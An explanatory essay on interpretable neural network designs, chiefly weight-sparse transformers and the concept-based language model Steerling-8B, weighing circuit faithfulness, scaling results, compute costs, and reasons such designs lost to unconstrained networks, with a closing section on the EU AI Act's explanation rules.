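Training begins with all the weights available. After each update, the training algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. It still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The models' activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero.

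A neuron in an ordinary (*dense*) transformer connects to thousands of others. In the sparse models, it has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training favours storing it in only a few.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao's team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each one, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

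The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The training penalises both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

One circuit closes quotation marks. Python allows a string to begin with a single or double quote, but it must end with the same kind. The circuit works as follows:

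1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes active for either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head looks for the opening quote. In attention, the latest token compares its *query* with the *key* of each earlier token, turns the results into shares with a softmax, and adds up the tokens' *values* in those proportions. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is constant.
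3. A positive result favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a single quote.

For illustration, suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening quote, and the keys of four other tokens are 0. The opening quote then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 4) ≈ 99% of the attention. If the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about 0.99 when the opening quote's value is +1 and about −0.99 when it is −1.

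The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and the full model fails without it. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

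The model counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also made it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Both errors occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, so they are better evidence than the circuit's small size that the circuit explains the model's behavior. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

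These examples were not typical, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day interpreting each one by hand. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the explanation omits have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

### Circuit size and scale

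On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction error on its training data. However, the sparse model required far more compute.

Making a model of fixed size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because training can distribute those weights over more possible connections. Longer training improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

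The team could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. By comparison, Anthropic had tested SoLU in a model with 50 billion parameters. Even in the small sparse models, circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit that gives the right answers may still work differently from the model that contains it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced OpenAI's result. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks. On a third task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

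Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the model had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of predicting "she" or "he". Choosing which nodes to switch off is a form of training and can create behaviour the original model did not have.

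Pruning also changed what some parts did. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that had focused on the name attended equally to every token after pruning.

The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using examples in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model could not have relied on the second rule, because it still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that used the second rule, and these circuits almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

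Drori set discarded nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits in these experiments, but Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The criticism concerns pruning and does not show that sparse training fails. OpenAI's team had also acknowledged that its circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires the model to keep working when researchers replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit could not depend on a convenient combination.

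### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning. They set one nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short Python rule describing those places. Zeroing one weight in OpenAI's model, for example, changed its predictions at the words "import" and "from".

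For a rule to succeed, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on prediction error, while restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a successful rule.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
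|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The result supports sparse training without relying on the pruning method that Drori criticised. It also shows that 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they reach that majority by counting the weights that are zero.

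The rules cover only nearby tokens, so the method may miss weights that respond to broader meanings. They also describe when a weight matters but not what it does. In one neuron that detected numbers, different incoming weights responded to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would hide.

### Why sparse models are slow

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A survey of interpretable language models by Yutong Gao and colleagues cites the OpenAI work as an example of a design that stays competitive at scale, but this much extra computation contradicts that description.

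Sparse models need less arithmetic, but current chips cannot take full advantage of this. The H100, a chip widely used for AI, has tensor cores that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. They can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while its other circuits can do about 60 trillion. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights has about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768. Processing just the nonzero weights on the slower circuits is faster only when they make up less than 1% of all weights. Tensor cores can skip some zeros that follow a regular pattern, but this at most doubles their speed.

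Training also takes extra computation and memory because the computer calculates updates for all the weights, including those at zero, and stores running averages of those updates. OpenAI's researchers left faster sparse routines out of training because rebuilding their software to use them would have slowed their experiments. Better engineering could therefore reduce this overhead. But the researchers argue that even a specially designed chip could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, since it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

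Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity ensures clean connections at "a terrible cost". He described having to train a new model as a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models are unlikely to replace the most capable dense ones, so OpenAI's team tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a *bridge* between the two before every attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back.

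Training optimizes the bridges to convert accurately between the two models. It also runs mixtures of the models, starting in one, crossing a bridge, and finishing in the other. The output should match the dense model's wherever the crossing occurs. Each run crosses only once because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every added block.

In a test with four-layer models, the researchers found the sparse channel that recorded the type of an opening quote. They changed its value from "double" to "single", used a bridge to convert the change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

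These experiments show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that influences the answer, but not that the dense model calculates the answer in the same steps as the sparse one. To show that, researchers would need to use the sparse circuit to predict new mistakes by the dense model, and confirm that disabling the corresponding steps in the dense model disrupts the behaviour as expected. They would also need to check that the bridges do not leave out important computations. The bracket experiment is encouraging because long lists caused errors in both kinds of model, but it did not use bridges.

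Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, to save computation. They also hope to train readable models as capable as GPT-3, then look for the patterns found there in larger models. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the first plan would combine a readable architecture with post-hoc interpretation.

Other researchers have tried to extract simple circuits directly from dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks a trained model's weights into sparse parts, which removes the need to train a sparse model. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used these neurons to trace circuits. If this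 holds widely, there is less reason to use a hundred times as much compute to get sparse weights.

OpenAI released its sparse models, and other interpretability researchers have used them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of AI models, built pages that describe the neurons and residual channels of one of them, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim made a similar reference for that model's individual weights.

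## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with named concepts

With sparse training, people have to work out what each part of a model means afterwards. Guide Labs, which helped build the PRISM prototype models, chose the meanings first. It labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with named concepts and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to detect those concepts and form its output from them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report that this reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with model size. Their result is the strongest recent challenge to the view that interpretable models must perform worse.

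### From classifiers to generators

A list of attributes may be enough to tell bird species apart, but a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and no practical list of concepts determines the next word. Generative concept models have therefore kept a second, unlabelled channel.

Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and her co-authors introduced such a design, the *concept bottleneck generative model*, in 2024. Information passes through both labelled concepts and unlabelled variables, and a penalty pushes the two towards perpendicular directions so that they store different information. Ismail's group extended the idea to protein language models in 2025.

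CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, applied it to text. According to the survey by Yutong Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM has an unlabelled path beside its concept layer and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that path. Its concepts suited narrow tasks. The ones for sorting news stories were categories such as sport, business and technology.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

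Guide Labs needed concepts for everything in a general training corpus, from "machine learning" down to "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". It built a labelling system called Atlas, starting with 6.6 million documents cut into 44 million short chunks. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, and Mistral Small named the rest. The team then merged near-duplicates and added short lists of tones, demographic references and alignment-related categories, which brought the library to 33,732 labels. A smaller model learned to apply these labels and annotated 11 billion chunks.

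These labels are noisy. Mistral also rated how strongly each concept was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels for new text averaged 2.94. On small samples, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

A concept may have a fluent label but not be one that people would recognise, so the team ran a human study. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*, which is a word's frequency in chunks with that concept divided by its frequency overall. If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people tried to name the concept behind each list. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and none in 17%.

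Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of these lists without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that Mistral names a list of words at least as well as people do. But the test covered about 0.1% of the library and concerned words in the training text, so it doesn't show that the labels accurately describe the matching parts of Steerling-8B.

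### Adding up a word's score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens. It writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens, starting with the token it can predict most confidently. The concept module does not depend on diffusion, and the team also built it into ordinary next-token transformers.

The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. One small network uses h to give every named concept an activation between 0 and 1, and another does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts. Each concept also has a learned direction, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, giving k̂ for the named concepts and û for the unlabelled ones. The residual ε is whatever they leave out:

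h = k̂ + û + ε

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a word y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are the activations, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the directions, and W_y is the list of output weights for the word. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at any position.

Suppose the model has to complete "The judge rejected the", and three concepts are active. The numbers in this example are made up.

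| Part | Activation | Contribution to "appeal" | Contribution to "offer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court proceedings (named) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Business negotiation (named) | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Residual | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total score | – | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If these were the only two possible words, the softmax would give "appeal" a probability of 80%. Setting the court concept to zero would change the scores to 1.0 and 2.3 and reduce the probability to 21%. Anyone can calculate this effect exactly in advance, as long as everything else stays fixed.

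As in PRISM, however, the residual makes up any difference, so the equation would hold even if the concepts were meaningless. Whether they are meaningful therefore depends on the training. One penalty makes the named activations match the labels, another makes the unlabelled concepts reproduce what the named ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two. Training also drops the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

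A true bottleneck would have no residual, and an earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), has none in its formula. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its margin over chance.

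Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual *after* training had only a small effect on several tests. The two results can both be right, because a transformer trained with the residual can develop whatever representation works best, and the unlabelled concepts can then learn to copy most of it.

### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a word's score that comes through the concept module, ignoring plus and minus signs. For "appeal" in the example, this share is (3.7 + 0.5)/4.6 = 91%. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further stage, and 89.3% after the team tuned the model to follow instructions.

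These figures combine named and unlabelled concepts. The share for "appeal" would still be 91% if the named concepts supplied 0.5 and the unlabelled concepts supplied 3.7. Up to four times as many unlabelled concepts as named ones can be active at once, so the share that people can read from labels may be far below 89%.

Some unlabelled concepts have a clear meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. But finding these meanings is post-hoc interpretation, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

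The named concepts can also make up most of a word's score without affecting which word the model chooses. Suppose they add 10 points to each of two words, while the residual adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Measured by absolute size, the concepts account for 91% of the contributions to each score, but the first word wins only because of the residual.

Another concern is leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The early stages of training often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labels, which limits leakage. The later stages used only predicted activations and adjusted the whole model together, much like the joint training that caused leakage in image models.

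None of their four main measures would detect this leakage. They cover how well the named activations match the labels, how far named and unlabelled concepts overlap, how much of the score passes through the module, and whether the words a concept makes more likely fit its name. The final model averaged 3.81 out of 5 on the last measure, as rated by Mistral. The limit of 32 active named concepts leaves less room for leakage than thousands would, but Srivastava's team found that irrelevant concepts kept working in image models until the limit was lowered to about five.

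As with PRISM, only the last step is readable. Madsen and colleagues write that they do not claim the entire model is understandable, and the 32 transformer layers below the module are as opaque as any others.

To find out which words in the prompt mattered, the team uses integrated gradients, an existing post-hoc method that tracks the output as each word changes gradually from a neutral baseline to its real value. The method suits Steerling-8B better than an ordinary language model because it needs a baseline that stands for "no word". Steerling-8B was trained throughout with a mask token in that role, while an ordinary language model has no such token.

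The model's third kind of explanation is a set of training passages retrieved for their similarity to its output. The February announcement describes this as tracing the output to the training data that "drove" it. The later paper claims only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they caused it.

### The scaling experiments

The evidence on compute requirements comes from four families of models: an ordinary next-token transformer, a diffusion transformer, and a version of each with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues chose four compute budgets for each family. At each budget, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest prediction error. They then fitted a power law, error = a · C^α, where C is compute. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent α.

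| Family | Exponent α | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and imposes no growing penalty. They don't believe that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, although the exponents imply this if taken literally. The library has the same number of concepts at every model size, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the small concept models at an unusual disadvantage and makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper than it is.

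Another fit estimates the error that would remain with unlimited compute. For next-token models it is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. This limit should depend mainly on how unpredictable the text is, and it is not obvious how a module that restricts a model could lower it by a third. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.52 to 1.93, and 0.49 to 1.59), so the experiments were probably too small to show how the two kinds of model compare at large scale.

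The compute budgets in the comparison ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the team puts the range at three orders of magnitude. Only Steerling-8B itself, at 7.6 × 10²², extends the range further. It used 760 times the largest budget for an ordinary model, which was 10²⁰. The team reports no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, which would have been the fair baseline.

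The small concept models predicted Steerling-8B's error quite well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. This shows that the error of such models is predictable, but not how much better an ordinary model would have done. The best direct evidence that the module barely reduces performance still comes from small models. Ismail and colleagues had trained three sizes of each family with and without the module, and the average accuracy of each pair on five tests stayed close throughout training.

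All four interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small models. We would expect the opposite if larger networks had more ways around the constraint. In the large model, however, the measure of overlap between named and unlabelled concepts rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. A later stage reduced it to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86, higher than before that stage.

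### Comparison with other small models

Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. The table compares its average test scores with those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
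| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B's score is about 11% lower, close to the paper's figure of 10%. After instruction tuning, the gap widens to 26%. The base model's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The extra training raised its score on that test from 14.0 to 44.4. On the other six tests, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

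This table can't show how much readability lowers performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and training methods. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from mistakes unrelated to the concepts. For example, its training schedule hid too many tokens late in the main run, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the later stage restored it. The comparison does show that a model with a concept module can match small open models from 2023, but it provides little evidence about the far larger models that most people now use.

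### Turning concepts up and down

If the concepts take part in the computation, changing them should change what the model writes. To strengthen a concept, the team adds its direction to h in several of the later transformer layers. They tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The team combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

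| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered the model toward them, so a readable concept module was not enough to make the model steerable. The team then trained the model to respond to steering, using text with concept labels on individual tokens. This helped, but the combined score for steering was still just below what a plain prompt had achieved on the earlier version, and the team gives no prompting score for the later one. Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but it considerably lowers the quality of the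 output.

The simple arithmetic of the output layer does not apply to interventions in earlier layers, because their effects pass through the opaque part of the network. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction in an ordinary language model that steered it towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other directions each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt did not test Steerling-8B, whose training might prevent such effects, but the results are a reason to test each intervention instead of trusting its label.

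To suppress a concept, the team pushes in the opposite direction and lowers the scores of the words the concept makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates this on a prompt that led the model to give instructions for explosive devices. The company traced the output to particular concepts and suppressed them without retraining the model. This would be useful if it works reliably, but a demonstration on chosen prompts doesn't show how often it fails or whether a determined user could get around it.

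### Outside tests and users

Independent tests of Steerling-8B's explanations are hard to find. In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus compared the model's concept module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. Simulus worried that training the module to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This worry is mistaken about the last step, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. It is more plausible for the layers below, which might reach a decision in some other way and activate suitable concepts as a by-product.

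Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the answer. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a product built on Steerling-8B. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the product as an invitation-only research preview. The company has also released the base model's weights, so other researchers could check the explanations. The clearest sign of outside use so far is *Steerling-8B Demo*, a web page apparently made by an independent developer, where visitors can turn concepts up or down and watch the model fill in its text.

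## Why the unconstrained networks won

The seven designs fell behind for different reasons. Some were slow or inaccurate, some never became readable, and Steerling-8B is too new to say it has lost. The performance gaps in the table are not directly comparable, because some were measured against matched baselines and others against networks with far more data or compute.

| Design | Promise | Performance gap | What tests found | Adoption |
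|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | A tree of parts and wholes for every image | About 30 points on ImageNet, against much larger networks | No tree, nearly fixed routes, many dead capsules | A niche in fields with little labelled data |
| Disentangled GANs | One meaning per control | Almost no extra computation, but all GANs later lost ground to diffusion | Unlabelled data alone cannot pick out the right axes | Engineers now find controls in finished generators |
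| Part-specific filters | One object part per filter | 0.2 to 3.3 points in single-category tests, a gain in others | Clearer filters, though an extra ordinary layer gave part of the gain | Mostly surveys and follow-ups from the same circle |
| Prototype networks | Decisions by resemblance to known examples | 0.3 to 3.5 points on newer CNNs | Faint noise moved the matches, and pictures of cars could "explain" birds | Medical research, with no clear routine use |
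| Concept bottlenecks | Decisions from named concepts alone | 3.7 to 7.8 points on birds in 2020, about 1 point or less on easy tasks now | Scores carried unlabelled information, and random concepts worked almost as well | Much research, little use where accuracy is critical |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits small enough to trace | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | One circuit predicted real mistakes, but pruning can invent circuits | Other interpretability researchers |
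| Steerling-8B | Words chosen through named concepts | About 11% below similar open models, which used more compute | The last step adds up exactly, but nobody has measured leakage | An invitation-only product and an outside demo |

### Accuracy and computing cost

Poor performance is a good explanation for why weight-sparse transformers lost, since few companies would pay hundreds of times as much for a model of equal ability. It is also a good explanation for why capsule networks lost on anything harder than small images.

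Lost accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the designs that lost only a few points. Even a loss that small can matter. With ResNet-152, ProtoPNet made 19% more mistakes identifying birds than the same CNN without prototypes. But participants in the HIVE study said they would accept a larger loss than that to keep explanations. InfoGAN's code added almost no computation, and the concept bottleneck for knee X-rays lost no accuracy.

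### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a more general explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Researchers build in what they know because it helps at first. Then computation gets cheaper, progress with the hand-built method levels off, and a simpler method overtakes it.

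In Sutton's first example, chess programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed searches for edges and cylinders in favor of networks with little built-in structure beyond convolution and a few invariances.

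Capsules fit this account closely. Sutton warns against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and a capsule network has built-in assumptions about objects and viewpoints. CapsNet did well on digits in 2017 with fewer parameters than the network it was compared with, but failed to scale to photographs. Zhang's filters also fit, because their templates assume that an animal consists of compact parts, each at one position.

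Weight-sparse transformers do not fit this explanation, because nobody built any knowledge of Python into them. They lose because they achieve less with each unit of computation. InfoGAN is a doubtful case because, although diffusion models won partly by using more computation on each image, they beat GANs both with and without readable codes. Concept bottlenecks have even benefited from scale, because builders now place them on top of large pretrained networks, and the bottleneck's accuracy rises with the network's.

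The essay is also only about performance. It gives a reason not to expect hand-picked concepts to raise accuracy in the long run, but it doesn't show that they must lower it by much. Madsen and colleagues argue that the loss stays small. They expect the concept module, which holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, to hold less than 1% in the largest models if the library of concepts doesn't grow. But their goal is a library of millions of concepts, which would raise that share again, and their matched comparisons stop far below the scale at which Sutton's lesson would matter most.

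### Chips and software

Some ideas win because they suit the available chips and software, an effect the capsule survey cited as the "hardware lottery". Neural networks once lost for this reason. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, but these methods needed huge numbers of parallel multiplications and the processors of the time worked mostly in sequence. GPUs, which chipmakers had developed for video games, could do the multiplications in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

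A design that loses on today's chips may win on later ones. Capsule networks, for example, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on accelerators, according to a summary of Barham and Isard's paper, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*. In one test, a compiler needed about 17 minutes of searching to beat a hand-written version of a single routine, and a whole model contains many routines. For an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching still produced code eight times slower than the version engineers had already tuned by hand.

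Sparse weights are the other clear case of a design held back by hardware, although OpenAI's researchers doubted that even a purpose-built chip would close the gap. Hardware explains little of the rest of the table. ProtoPNet adds a distance calculation to a standard CNN, a concept bottleneck can be an ordinary layer with a different number of neurons, and PRISM, the prototype language model, trained almost as fast as an ordinary transformer. These designs ran on the same chips as their competitors and had nearly the same software support.

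### Paying for labels or hoping for meanings

Concept labels took a lot of work to produce. The bird dataset required millions of human judgements, and Madsen and colleagues found no concept library large enough for a modern training corpus, so they had to build one before training Steerling-8B. An ordinary language model needs no such labels, because the right answer for every prediction is already in the text.

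The cost of concept labels helps explain why concept bottlenecks spread slowly before 2023. It doesn't explain much after that, when language models began to write concepts cheaply but the bottlenecks still leaked information. It also doesn't apply to InfoGAN, Zhang's filters or weight-sparse transformers, which used no concept labels.

Those label-free designs had a different problem. If nobody specifies the meanings, training won't necessarily find the ones people use. InfoGAN's axes could come out rotated, and Zhang's filters sometimes learned regions of an animal that have no name.

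### Pretrained models, and structure that appeared unasked

From about 2020, new architectures also had to compete with general models that others had already trained at great expense. An engineer with a few hundred medical scans could adapt one of these models in an afternoon or so. A readable network trained from scratch on the same scans started at a disadvantage because it lacked that earlier training, not because it was readable.

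The designs that are still active have mostly adapted to this. Recent bottlenecks and prototype methods take their features from pretrained image networks, and SliderSpace finds its controls in a finished diffusion model. Research on language models has moved the same way. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 papers on finding and changing the internal parts of language models, nearly all of it work on models already trained for other purposes. This is weak evidence, because a count of papers reflects where researchers put their effort, not which approach works better. Large pretrained models also don't explain the early trouble with capsules and part-specific filters, which arose on small datasets before such models were common.

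Ordinary networks also learned some of the structure the designers wanted to impose. Scene classifiers had developed object detectors by 2014, before anyone proposed part-specific filters, and StyleGAN's channels gave artists usable controls without InfoGAN's extra term. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dravid and others in which certain groups of neurons became more selective, and closer to having a single meaning each, as the network grew.

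This probably did more than anything else to make InfoGAN unnecessary, but it is a poor substitute for a concept bottleneck. Finding a neuron that happens to respond to bone spurs does not show that a diagnosis depends on them, and structure that covers only part of the network cannot give a doctor that assurance.

### What buyers and regulators asked for

Weak demand is harder to measure. People say they want explanations, as the HIVE participants did, and consumer groups have lobbied for them. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, says it helped get a right to explanation into the EU's AI Act, and argues that people cannot challenge a refusal of credit or a job without knowing the reason. It asks for useful explanations of decisions, but not for a particular kind of network.

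The AI Act takes a similar approach. In the European Commission's current edition of the law, Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that organisations can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, *where applicable*, the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available".

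Neither article mentions a type of model. A company could apparently comply by using an unconstrained network with good documentation and a post-hoc tool, and the wording about available tools seems to allow for this. Rudin's proposal to forbid some black boxes was much stricter.

The rules also come too late to have affected the designs of the 2010s. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that already have their own safety rules. Annex III includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Its rules were originally due in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them.

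Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is uncertain when this right takes effect. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which would leave out Article 86 because it is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules that define them.

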